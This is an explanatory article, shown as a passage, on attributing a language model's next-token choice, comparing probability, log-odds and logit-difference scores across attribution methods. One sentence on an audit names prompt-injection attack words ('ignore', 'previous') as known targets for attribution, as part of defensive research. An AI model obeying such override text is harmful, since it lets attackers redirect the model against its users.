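# Explaining a language model's next-token choice through the log-odds of the target token

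## How a language model scores the next token, and what attribution means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token, usually a word or part of a word, that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer. To explain why a model wrote a particular word, people often start with one such step. They take a number that measures how strongly the model favoured the word and divide it among the words before it. The resulting list is called an attribution. It might show, for example, that "France" adds 2 to the score of "Paris" and "capital" adds 1. The number is often the word's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. Researchers disagree about whether log-odds is the best number to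 divide and how much an attribution reveals.

### From tokens to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word; punctuation marks also count. Most common English words are one token each, while rarer ones are split into several. For example, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty", according to Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can write. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, according to the same post.

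The prefix is all the tokens before the next one. It consists of the prompt, which a user or developer supplies, and the generated prefix, which the model has already written in reply. Each new token joins the prefix before the model predicts the next one.

For a given prefix the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then

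$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the formula with a four-word vocabulary, and the example here is the same size. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Lyon", "the" and "a", and that after the prefix "The capital of France is" their logits are 5, 2, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.41, 7.39, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 165.91, so the probability of "Paris" is 148.41 / 165.91, or 0.8945.

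The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 105, 102, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities, so we can't tell how likely "Paris" is from its logit of 5 alone.

The model computes the probabilities, and a separate rule selects the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Paris". It produces the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often repetitive. Most systems therefore sample instead, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling would produce "Paris" about nine times in ten and "the" about once in 22. Many systems also divide all logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.995, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.632. An attribution usually concerns the probabilities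 at temperature 1, before a token is drawn.

### Probability, log-odds and logit difference

Several numbers can measure how strongly the model favours a token. The target token is the token being examined, and the score is the number that an attribution divides. All logarithms here are natural.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.8945 | −0.11 | 8.48 | 2.14 |
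| Lyon | 2 | 0.0445 | −3.11 | 0.047 | −3.07 |
| the | 2 | 0.0445 | −3.11 | 0.047 | −3.07 |
| a | 1 | 0.0164 | −4.11 | 0.017 | −4.09 |

The log-probability, log *p*, is zero when the token is certain and falls without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. During a model's initial training, developers adjust the network to raise the log-probability of each actual next token in a huge body of text.

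The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability that some other token comes instead, *p*/(1−*p*). For "Paris" that is 0.8945 / 0.1055, so the model rates "Paris" about eight and a half times as likely as all the other tokens together. The log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio, 2.14. They are zero when the target has a probability of one half, positive above that and negative below. In terms of logits,

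$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = u_t - \log\sum_{j\neq t} e^{u_j}$$

where $t$ is the target token. For "Paris" this gives 5 − 2.86 = 2.14: the target's own logit, less a single number that pools its competitors.

A logit difference compares the target with one other token, which researchers call the foil. If the target is "Paris", with a logit of 5, and the foil is "Lyon", with a logit of 2, the difference is 5 − 2 = 3. This difference equals log($p_t$/$p_f$), the log-odds of the target against the foil, ignoring all other tokens. Since $e^3$ is about 20, the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Lyon".

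"Logit" can mean either the raw score that goes into softmax or, in statistics, the function log(*p*/(1−*p*)), and the two are often confused. In papers on attribution, a "logit-scaled" probability means the log-odds.

### Next-token prediction as classification

A classifier sorts an input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, and usually gives each category a probability. A language model does this at every step, with the tokens in its vocabulary as the categories. Walker and Ewetz (2025) conclude in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method built for classifiers can explain the generation of a single token. The analyst treats the target token as the category to explain and the prefix tokens as the input features.

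The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. For a language model, Walker and Ewetz write it as a mapping from the model, the target token $x_t$ and the prefix $(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ to a list of numbers $(s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$, one for each token of the prefix. Each number is positive if its token raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

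Most methods obtain these numbers through the same routine:

1. Fix the text, including everything that precedes the token in question.
2. Choose the target token. Usually it is the one that the model wrote, but any token in the vocabulary will do.
3. Choose a score, and compute it for the target after the unaltered prefix.
4. Alter the prefix by deleting, masking or replacing some of its tokens.
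5. Run the model on the altered prefix and compute the score of the same target again.
6. Repeat the alteration and the re-scoring as often as the method requires, and convert the changes in score into a number for each token.

The fifth step depends on keeping the target fixed, even when the model would have written something else after the altered prefix. Analysts do this by teacher forcing, in which they feed the model a fixed text and record the probability it gives to each token. The name comes from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always receives the correct preceding words, not its own earlier guesses.

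An example from the documentation of SHAP, an open-source library for attribution, shows why teacher forcing is needed. *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* examines which nationality, inserted into the sentence "I know many people who are [target]", makes a model likely to produce the token "vodka" in the reply "They love their vodka!" If the model generated its own replies, it might answer each version of the sentence differently, and most of the answers might not contain "vodka". Teacher forcing keeps the reply fixed, so only the probabilities of its tokens change. SHAP's teacher-forcing component applies softmax to the logits and computes log-odds for the tokens in the reply.

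The routine requires token probabilities. Some companies that sell access to a model return none, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. In either case, an analyst can still check whether the model's top choice changes, but Mindful Modeler notes that this gives much rougher explanations, particularly of tokens that were never the top choice.

SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* gives GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, the prefix "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". It treats the 100 most likely next tokens as separate categories and uses log-odds as the score. The target "cave" scores −2.91, a probability of about 5%. With the whole prefix masked, it scores −12.57, a probability of between three and four in a million. The attribution divides the difference of 9.66 among the 15 tokens of the prefix. The final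 "a" receives 4.80, the "in" before it 2.87, and "living" 1.27. The two tokens that make up "unicorns" receive 1.20 between them, while "scientists" and "discovered" receive slightly negative values. Most of the difference is therefore attributed to the final "in a", which makes a noun for a place grammatical as the next word, and much less to "unicorns".

### Four families of methods

The routine doesn't specify which alterations to make or how to combine the results. To compare the options, we can use a slightly larger version of the Paris example, with invented numbers. Suppose only "capital" and "France" can be removed from the prefix. The log-odds of "Paris" are 2.14 with both words present, 0.14 without "France", 1.14 without "capital" and −2.86 without either.

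**Leave-one-out** removes a single token and records how far the score falls. With $s(x)$ for the score after the full prefix and $s(x_{\setminus i})$ for the score without token $i$,

$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

"France" receives 2.14 − 0.14 = 2 and "capital" receives 1. The method is easy to understand and takes one run of the model per token plus one for the original. *ContextCite* (2024) reports an experiment that applies the same operation to larger units called sources, such as sentences of the context. A source counts as relevant if removing it changes the probability of a statement in the response by a factor of at least two. Leave-one-out can miss tokens that can substitute for one another. In the Paris example, the two scores add up to 3, but removing both words lowers the log-odds by 5, because each word partly makes up for the other's absence when only one is removed.

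**Shapley values** deal with this by averaging over contexts. They come from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ the score when only the tokens in the subset $S$ are present. The value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

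The bracket is the gain from adding the token to a given subset, and the fraction weights the subsets so that every order of adding tokens counts equally. "France" raises the score by 4 if it enters first (from −2.86 to 1.14) and by 2 if it enters after "capital", so its value is the average, 3. The gains for "capital" are 3 and 1, so its value is 2. The values now add up to 5, the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

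That additivity is the main attraction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, groups six existing methods into one class, in which an explanation is a sum of contributions, and uses results from game theory to argue that Shapley values are the unique solution within that class. The drawback is that the number of subsets doubles with every token. The unicorn sentence, with 15 tokens, has 32,768. Practical versions therefore sample subsets, which still takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, according to Mindful Modeler. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) instead uses only subsets that respect the sentence's grammatical structure, but its contributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the total.

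**Linear surrogate models** replace the language model, for this one prediction, with a simple formula. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The analyst looks for a constant $b$ and weights $w_i$ such that

$$s(z) \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

and reads the weights as the attribution. LIME, a widely used method of this family, works with indicators of this sort for the words of a text, as *midr* (2025) describes. For language models the usual recipe is the one from ContextCite, which *AttriBoT* (2024) sets out in detail: draw random patterns of which sources to keep, run the model once on each altered context, record the change in the log-odds of the response, and fit the weights by Lasso regression. Lasso penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This helps because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage, and *Learning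 to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that the fit can then succeed with fewer runs than there are sources. The same paper fits log-odds instead of probabilities on the ground that they are a more natural target for a linear formula.

An ordinary least-squares fit to the four Paris scores gives weights of 3 for "France" and 2 for "capital", with a constant of −2.36. The formula predicts 2.64 for the full prefix, but the true score is 2.14. No choice of weights fits all four scores exactly, because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the overlap between the two words.

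**Integrated gradients** look inside the network instead of switching tokens on and off. A model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and these numbers can change by small amounts. The gradient states how fast the score rises or falls as each of them changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), where the method first appeared, draws a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients along it:

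$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the score, $x_i$ is one number in the input and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. For text, the paper suggests an embedding of zeros as the baseline. The contributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, which Shapley values share. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the method's inventors found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%. The method requires access to the network's weights. It also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the real text, most of which don't correspond to any sequence of tokens.

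### What every attribution has to settle in advance

Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that its results are meaningful only relative to the choices behind them. Explaining a next-token prediction requires three such choices, whatever the method: which score to divide, which tokens can receive a share of it, and what counts as a token being absent.

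Sources differ considerably in the score they divide. Amara and colleagues use the probability of the next token, Mindful Modeler uses the log-probability, and SHAP's component for next-token prediction uses the log-odds, while Sarpong and Commey take the logit of the chosen category as their standard case. Removing the same token can give quite different attributions under these scores. Suppose the four logits after removing "France" are 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon", 2 for "the" and 2 for "a", which fits the log-odds of 0.14 above. The attribution to "France" is then 2 in log-odds, 0.52 in log-probability and 0.36 in probability. It is only 1 in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon", because removing "France" also lowered the logit for "Lyon".

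An analyst can assign credit to the entire prefix or only to the prompt, which makes a large difference once the model has written several sentences of its own. An analyst can also give a group of tokens a single attribution. This suits a three-token place name, since removing only one of its tokens makes little sense, and for long documents whole sentences or paragraphs are a common unit. Tokens outside the chosen set still affect the model. In the Paris example, "The", "of" and "is" received no credit, and the starting score of −2.86 includes whatever they contributed without showing it separately.

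Absence is the least obvious of the three, because a language model has no natural way to represent a missing token. Deleting "France" leaves the broken string "The capital of is". Replacing it with "Italy" keeps the grammar but measures the effect of "France" relative to "Italy". Amara and colleagues use an empty token in one version of their tests and random words in another, and integrated gradients typically start from zeros. In the unicorn example, SHAP replaces missing tokens with an ellipsis and merges neighbouring ellipses into one. The score of −12.57 is therefore for "cave" when the only context is "...", and the 4.80 assigned to the final "a" measures its effect relative to an ellipsis.

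## Explaining the target token against all other tokens

Dividing the target's log-odds among the tokens of a prefix explains why the model favoured the target over all other tokens combined. The arguments for using log-odds are that independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, that it has no upper or lower limit, and that it doesn't flatten when the model is almost certain. The main objections are that words in a text are rarely independent evidence, and that log-odds can make a change between two tiny probabilities look important.

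### The target's logit and its pooled competitors

The formula for log-odds in terms of logits follows from softmax. Write $Z$ for the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over the whole vocabulary. The target's probability is $e^{u_t}/Z$, and the probability of all the other tokens together is the sum of their exponentials divided by the same $Z$. In the ratio of the two, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{e^{u_t}/Z}{\sum_{j\neq t}e^{u_j}/Z}=\frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_{j\neq t}e^{u_j}}$$

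Taking logarithms gives the earlier formula, $u_t-\log\sum_{j\neq t}e^{u_j}$. The subtracted term is the log-sum-exp of the competing logits, a kind of soft maximum. It is never smaller than the largest competing logit, and is close to it when all the others are far below. In the four-token example it is 2.86, somewhat above the largest competing logit of 2, mainly because "Lyon" and "the" are tied at that value.

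Subtracting this term separates changes that favour the target from changes that affect every token alike. Suppose removing "France" lowers the logit of "Paris" from 5 to 3 and leaves the other three logits alone. The log-odds of "Paris" fall by 2.00, from 2.14 to 0.14, and its probability falls by 0.36, from 0.89 to 0.53. Now suppose removing another word lowers all four logits by 2. The raw logit of "Paris" again falls from 5 to 3, so an attribution of the raw logit would give both words the same score. But the second removal doesn't change any probability, and the log-odds stay at 2.14.

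Each competitor affects the target's log-odds in proportion to its share of the probability not assigned to the target. "Lyon" and "the" each hold 42% of that probability and "a" holds 16%, so raising the logit of "Lyon" by 0.1 lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by about 0.04. Changes among the competitors can cancel. In the earlier version of this example, removing "France" lowered the logit of "Lyon" from 2 to 1 and raised the logit of "a" from 1 to 2, but the log-odds of "Paris" stayed at 0.14. To explain why the model preferred "Paris" to "Lyon" in particular, an analyst needs the difference between their logits instead.

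### Why independent evidence adds up

The argument from evidence starts with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the next token is the target, $\bar h$ the hypothesis that it is any other token, and $e$ a clue, such as the presence of "France" in the prefix. Dividing Bayes' rule for $h$ by Bayes' rule for $\bar h$ gives

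$$\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(\bar h\mid e)}=\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}\times\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}$$

The odds after seeing the clue are the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio: how much more common the clue is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition. If a second clue is independent of the first, both when $h$ is true and when it is false, its likelihood ratio simply joins the sum:

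$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e_1,e_2)}{P(\bar h\mid e_1,e_2)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}+\log\frac{P(e_1\mid h)}{P(e_1\mid \bar h)}+\log\frac{P(e_2\mid h)}{P(e_2\mid \bar h)}$$

Suppose the odds that a prefix continues with "Paris" are 1 to 1,000 before anyone reads the prefix, and that "France" is 50 times as common in prefixes that continue with "Paris" as in other prefixes, and "capital" 40 times as common. If the clues are independent, the odds become 1/1,000 × 50 × 40 = 2, a probability of two thirds. Taking natural logs turns this product into the sum −6.91 + 3.91 + 3.69 = 0.69, in which "France" contributes 3.91 whether it comes first or second. However, "France" raises the probability by 0.05 if it comes first and by 0.63 if it comes after "capital".

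The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits Good's writings between 1950 and 1985 with popularizing it. Good also observed that the weight of evidence contains everything the data reveal about the odds between two hypotheses. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) quotes this observation as a reason to use the weight of evidence as a measure of statistical evidence.

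*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recommends weight of evidence for explaining machine-learning models, partly because it always compares a hypothesis with an alternative. It also recommends the measure because it separates the starting log-odds from what each feature adds, so an input token doesn't get credit merely because the target is a common word. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* adds that some findings in cognitive neuroscience suggest that log-odds are a natural unit in human thinking. That would be a reason to expect people to understand such explanations, but not evidence that the explanations are accurate.

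### From classifiers to prefixes

The weight of evidence was in use for explaining classifiers well before large language models existed. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed in 2008 to measure a feature's importance by comparing a classifier's prediction with the prediction it would make if that feature were unknown. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues, adopts one of their measures:

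$$\mathrm{WE}_i(c\mid x)=\log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c\mid x)-\log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $c$ is the category, $x$ is the input, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits. A difference of 2 in natural log-odds is about 2.9 bits.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) applies the formula to image classifiers. Because a network's prediction rarely changes when a single pixel is unknown, the method treats small square patches as features. It replaces each patch several times with other plausible pixel values, averages the resulting probabilities, and subtracts the log-odds of that average from the original log-odds. The result is positive if the patch counted as evidence for the category and negative if it counted against it, in which case removing the patch raises the category's probability.

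With tokens in place of patches, the formula is leave-one-out with log-odds as the score. Bayes' rule also shows what the difference means:

$$\log\frac{P(x_i\mid c,\,x_{\setminus i})}{P(x_i\mid \bar c,\,x_{\setminus i})}$$

This is the weight of evidence of token $i$ once all the other tokens are known. The equality holds only if the second prediction is what a consistent predictor would give with token $i$ unknown. Averaging over plausible substitutes for the token approximates this prediction, but deleting the token does not, because a language model then processes the shortened prefix as if nothing were missing.

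There is one type of classifier for which the argument from evidence holds exactly. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that every feature is independent of the others within each category, so its log-odds are the starting log-odds plus one weight of evidence per feature. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, studied a version that multiplies each feature's term by a fixed weight. Call the weighted term $\ell_m$ for feature $m$. With two categories, they show that the feature's Shapley value is

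$$\phi_m=\ell_m-\mu_m$$

where $\mu_m$ is the average of that feature's term over the reference data. Good's theory of evidence and Shapley's theory of games therefore divide the log-odds in the same way, except that the Shapley value counts only the evidence above or below what the feature usually provides. The difference in starting point disappears when an analyst compares two inputs, because the constant is the same for both.

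Lemaire and Clérot also used these contributions to find similar records in 12 public datasets. When they predicted each record's category from its nearest neighbour, they were right 83.1% of the time on average, compared with 82.6% when they measured similarity by the separate log-likelihoods of the categories. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

### When clues overlap

Words in a text are rarely independent. Texts that mention France often mention its capital too, whatever word comes next. When two clues overlap, the second one's term has to take the first into account:

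$$\log\frac{P(e_2\mid h,e_1)}{P(e_2\mid \bar h,e_1)}$$

Suppose that among prefixes containing "France", "capital" is only 8 times as common before "Paris" as before other tokens, instead of 40 times. Its contribution after "France" falls from 3.69 to 2.08, and the final probability of "Paris" falls from 0.67 to 0.29. If "capital" comes first, it still contributes 3.69, but "France" contributes 2.30 instead of 3.91. The contributions again depend on the order, even on the log-odds scale. Shapley values average over the two orders, which gives 3.11 for "France" and 2.88 for "capital".

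These averages add up to the right total, but Shapley values do so for any score, including probability. The matching total is therefore not evidence that the model combined the clues by adding them.

Pooling all the other tokens can also make features dependent even if they are independent before each individual token. Suppose "France" and "capital" are independent before "Lyon" and also before "the", but both are more common before "Lyon". In the pool, a prefix containing "France" is more likely to continue with "Lyon", and so more likely to contain "capital". To extend their result to more than two categories, Lemaire and Clérot therefore have to make the additional assumption that the features are independent within the pool of all other categories. That assumption is very hard to defend with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

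*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) argues that the log-likelihood ratio can only weigh a hypothesis against its negation, but a measure of evidence should handle several rival hypotheses at once. In next-token prediction, one number therefore cannot show which competing tokens a clue helped or hurt.

*The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* warns that the likelihoods a machine-learning model uses may not match the true distribution of the data. A large log-odds attribution to "France" therefore shows how strongly the model's prediction depends on that word, which may differ from how strongly the word actually indicates "Paris". This isn't a defect when explaining the model, but it means the attribution can't be read as a fact about language.

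Bayes' rule gives a good reason to measure each clue in log-odds, and it shows under what conditions the measurements can be added. It doesn't establish that a language model meets those conditions. Researchers still use the idea. For example, *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses it as a standard for assessing other feature-importance explanations.

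### A scale without limits

The second, more practical argument is that probabilities are badly suited to additive explanations because they must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the probability of a target token is 0.1 with neither of two words present, 0.7 with only the first and 0.6 with only the second. Adding the gains of 0.6 and 0.5 to the starting value predicts an impossible probability of 1.2 with both words present.

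Log-probability has no lower limit but cannot exceed zero. Adding the two gains on that scale multiplies 0.1 by 7 and by 6, which gives an impossible probability of 4.2. On the log-odds scale, the same words add 3.04 and 2.60 to a starting value of −2.20. The total is 3.45, a probability of 0.97.

ContextCite and similar methods fit their linear formulas to log-odds because any sum of contributions in log-odds converts back to a valid probability. The prediction can still be wrong. In the first Paris example, "France" alone raised the log-odds by 4 from −2.86, and "capital" alone raised them by 3. Adding the two increases predicts log-odds of 4.14 and a probability of 0.98 when both words are present, but the true values were 2.14 and 0.89. Using log-odds removes the distortion caused by probabilities being limited to between 0 and 1, but any real overlap between the words remains.

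### Near certainty

The probability scale's limits of 0 and 1 also distort attributions well before a sum reaches them. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, each of which would be enough to make a model classify the patient as an emergency. Removing one sign might lower the log-odds substantially, from +4.5 to +2.8, but the probability only drops from 0.989 to 0.943, so an attribution in probability gives the removed sign just 0.046. The log-probability changes by 0.048, hardly more. The same 1.7 fall in log-odds from +0.85 to −0.85 would lower the probability by 0.40.

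This effect is called saturation. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is a factor of 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.989$. Language models are often nearly certain of the next token, for instance in the middle of a word or a common phrase, so saturation often causes problems when explaining generated text.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the analyst wants to know. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* compares a rise from 98% to 99.99% with a rise from 50% to 60%. The first increases the log-odds by 5.32 and the second by 0.41, so an analyst interested in evidence should rank the first far higher. An analyst who cares about percentage points should use probability instead, which ranks the second higher.

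The same page shows that the choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two features. Its toy model adds 1 to the score if feature A is above zero and 100 if feature B is above 1.5, and the input to be explained meets neither condition. On the unbounded score, A receives −0.51 and B receives −6.00, because B rarely meets its condition but adds 100 when it does. After the score is converted to a probability, A receives −0.113 and B receives −0.027, because the conversion caps B's effect and B still rarely meets its condition.

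### An audit of saturated models

Delaunay tested how much the choice between probability and log-odds matters for "System 1" decision models. These models take in a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single run without writing any text. Their probabilities are often above 0.95. TypeSafe AI released the first such model, Jev, in September 2026. Delaunay ran attributions on four of these models with open weights and 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

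The audit compared leave-one-out and LIME with two versions of KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by regression. One version divided the probability of the chosen answer among the words, and the other divided its log-odds against all the other answers. Both used the same model runs on at most 512 subsets of the words, so switching to log-odds required no extra runs.

Delaunay planted rules in the instructions to create cases with a known correct explanation. A rule told the model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". For some rules, any one of the two or three code words in the note was enough, while others required two together. The analysis covered the cases where the model obeyed the rule.

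The choice of scale made almost no difference to the ranking of individual words. When one code word was enough, KernelSHAP put all the code words at the top in every case, on both probability and log-odds. Leave-one-out did much worse, because when it removed one code word, the others kept the probability high. Only 71% of its top two words were code words when there were two, and 64% of its top three when there were three. When the rule required two words together, code words made up 100% of KernelSHAP's top words on probability and 98.1% on log-odds.

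The scale mattered more when Delaunay asked how the words worked together. For two words, this can be measured with the expression

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{first only})-v(\text{second only})+v(\text{neither})$$

where $v$ is the score. The result is negative if the words can replace each other and positive if each needs the other. The Shapley interaction index averages it over different selections of the surrounding words. The table gives the share of cases in which this index identified the right words and the right kind of rule.

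| Planted rule | Cases | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two code words | 28 | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three code words | 28 | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two code words | 26 | 100% | 92.0% |

Saturation explains the first two rows. Suppose a third code word is present, so that the probability is 0.990 without the other two, 0.998 with either one and 0.999 with both. The expression gives −0.007 in probability, which is easy to lose among other small effects, and −0.92 in log-odds. In the last row, the problem is with log-odds. When one of the required words is missing, the probability of "emergency" is close to zero, and log-odds magnify its small, meaningless fluctuations.

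Results on ordinary texts were mixed. In one test, Delaunay removed the words with the highest attributions and measured how far the answer's score fell. Across the four models, the log-odds version of KernelSHAP did better than the probability version when the score was log-odds (adjusted *p* = 0.004), but there was no detectable difference when the score was probability (*p* = 0.61). The first result is weaker than it looks, because a method that divides log-odds among the words has an advantage in a test that uses log-odds.

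An experiment on malicious prompts avoided this circularity by measuring the share of top-ranked words that were known attack words, such as "ignore" and "previous". With probabilities close to 1, this share was 22.8% for the log-odds version and 8.7% for the probability version. But leave-one-out, which used probability, did better than both, at 32.8%.

The audit supports using log-odds when a model is nearly certain and any one of several words could have produced the answer. In most other cases, it gives no reason to expect log-odds to rank single words differently. The audit also covers choices between two or three answers, often in artificial texts, whereas the log-odds of a token in free text combine the probabilities of an entire vocabulary.

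### How SHAP computes log-odds for generated text

The SHAP library has two components that use log-odds for language models. The unicorn example uses one of them, TopKLM, which explains a single step. TopKLM scores the ten most likely next tokens by default. Users can change that number or supply their own list of tokens, so they can explain a token that the model was unlikely to write.

TeacherForcing explains a fixed reply of several tokens by computing log-odds at each position, so every token has its own score and attribution. In the vodka example, SHAP gives "Russian" a contribution of 2.65 to the token "vodka" and −0.02 to the word "their" just before it.

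For a model that returns only text and no logits, SHAP approximates the log-odds with a second language model, which it calls a similarity model:

1. SHAP alters the prompt and sends it to the model under study, which writes a new reply.
2. SHAP gives the new reply to the similarity model as input.
3. The similarity model computes log-odds for the tokens of the original reply, given the new one.

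If removing a word from the prompt leaves the reply unchanged, the original reply should be easy to predict from the new one, so its log-odds should be high, whereas they should be low if the reply changes completely. Another model's log-odds therefore measure how similar the two replies are. They can show which words of the prompt affect the reply, but they aren't the log-odds that the original model gave to its own tokens. They also miss any change in probability too small to alter the text.

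### Very small probabilities

The vodka example also illustrates the most common complaint about log-odds, which is that a large change in log-odds can be a tiny change in probability. With the input sentence masked, the log-odds of "vodka" are −9.30, a probability of 0.009%. With "I know many people who are Russian." in place, they are −6.92, a probability of 0.099%, so the model would still almost never write "vodka". Yet "Russian" gets an attribution of 2.65, which is larger than the whole fall for "France" in the Paris example.

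The same thing happens on a larger scale in SHAP's unicorn example. The log-odds of "cave" rise from −12.57 to −2.91, and more than three quarters of that rise happens before its probability reaches 0.7%. Most of the credit in the explanation is therefore for raising "cave" from extremely unlikely to unlikely.

Switching to log-probability wouldn't help. The two scores differ by −log(1−*p*), which is practically zero for a rare token, so they magnify small probabilities almost equally. Using the probability itself avoids this problem but brings back saturation when *p* is near 1.

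One argument for log-odds is that a factor of 11 matters even for a rare token. In a million replies sampled at that position, "vodka" would appear about 990 times after the sentence about Russians and about 90 times after the masked sentence. A developer looking for the causes of a rare but harmful output would want to know this, but it would mostly distract someone asking why a model wrote an ordinary sentence. Reporting the probabilities before and after masking alongside the attribution lets readers judge whether the difference matters to them.

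Some analysts limit the problem by clipping extreme probabilities. Delaunay raises any probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001 and lowers any above 0.9999 to 0.9999, which keeps log-odds between −9.21 and +9.21. Moving these limits ten times closer to 0 and 1, or ten times further away, barely changed his rankings. But his models chose between only two or three answers. In a large vocabulary, nearly all tokens have tiny probabilities, so clipping can remove a good part of what the analyst wants to explain. In the unicorn example, it would raise the starting score of "cave" from −12.57 to −9.21 and cut the total by about a third.

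At the other end of the scale, computer arithmetic sets the limit. In the common 32-bit format, the largest probability below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, or about 0.99999994, which has log-odds of 16.6. Software that first computes a probability and then converts it to log-odds cannot return a higher finite value. It rounds slightly higher log-odds down to 16.6, and beyond about 17.3 the probability becomes exactly 1 and the log-odds infinite. Values just below the limit are also unreliable, because the next lower value the format allows is 15.9. Using 64-bit numbers raises the limit to about 36.7.

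The log-sum-exp formula avoids the problem because it never computes the probability. If the logit of "Paris" were 25 and the other three were still 2, 2 and 1, a 32-bit softmax would give "Paris" a probability of exactly 1, but subtracting the pooled logits would still give log-odds of 25 − 2.86 = 22.14.

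## Explaining the target token against one named alternative

A contrastive explanation breaks down the logit difference between the target token and a named alternative, called the foil. For instance, it can show why a model favoured "barking" over "crying", rather than over the whole vocabulary. Supporters argue that picking a word involves several decisions, and that a single attribution mixes the evidence for all of them. A logit difference is also easy to split into contributions from the parts of the network. Most objections concern the foil, because someone has to choose it and the explanation depends on that choice.

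### Several decisions in one word

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give GPT-2 the prefix "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". That word fits in at least three ways. It is a verb ending in "-ing", as the grammar requires after "from", and it is something that dogs do and that people want to stop. Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most credit to the token just before the target, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" rules out most of the vocabulary, but "crying" and "walking" would fit after it just as well.

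A foil isolates one of these decisions. With "crying" as the foil, Yin and Neubig found that "dog" favoured "barking". With "walking" as the foil, the word that favoured "barking" was "stop", which suits a verb for something annoying. "From" supports all three verbs, so most of its effect cancels when "barking" is compared with either foil.

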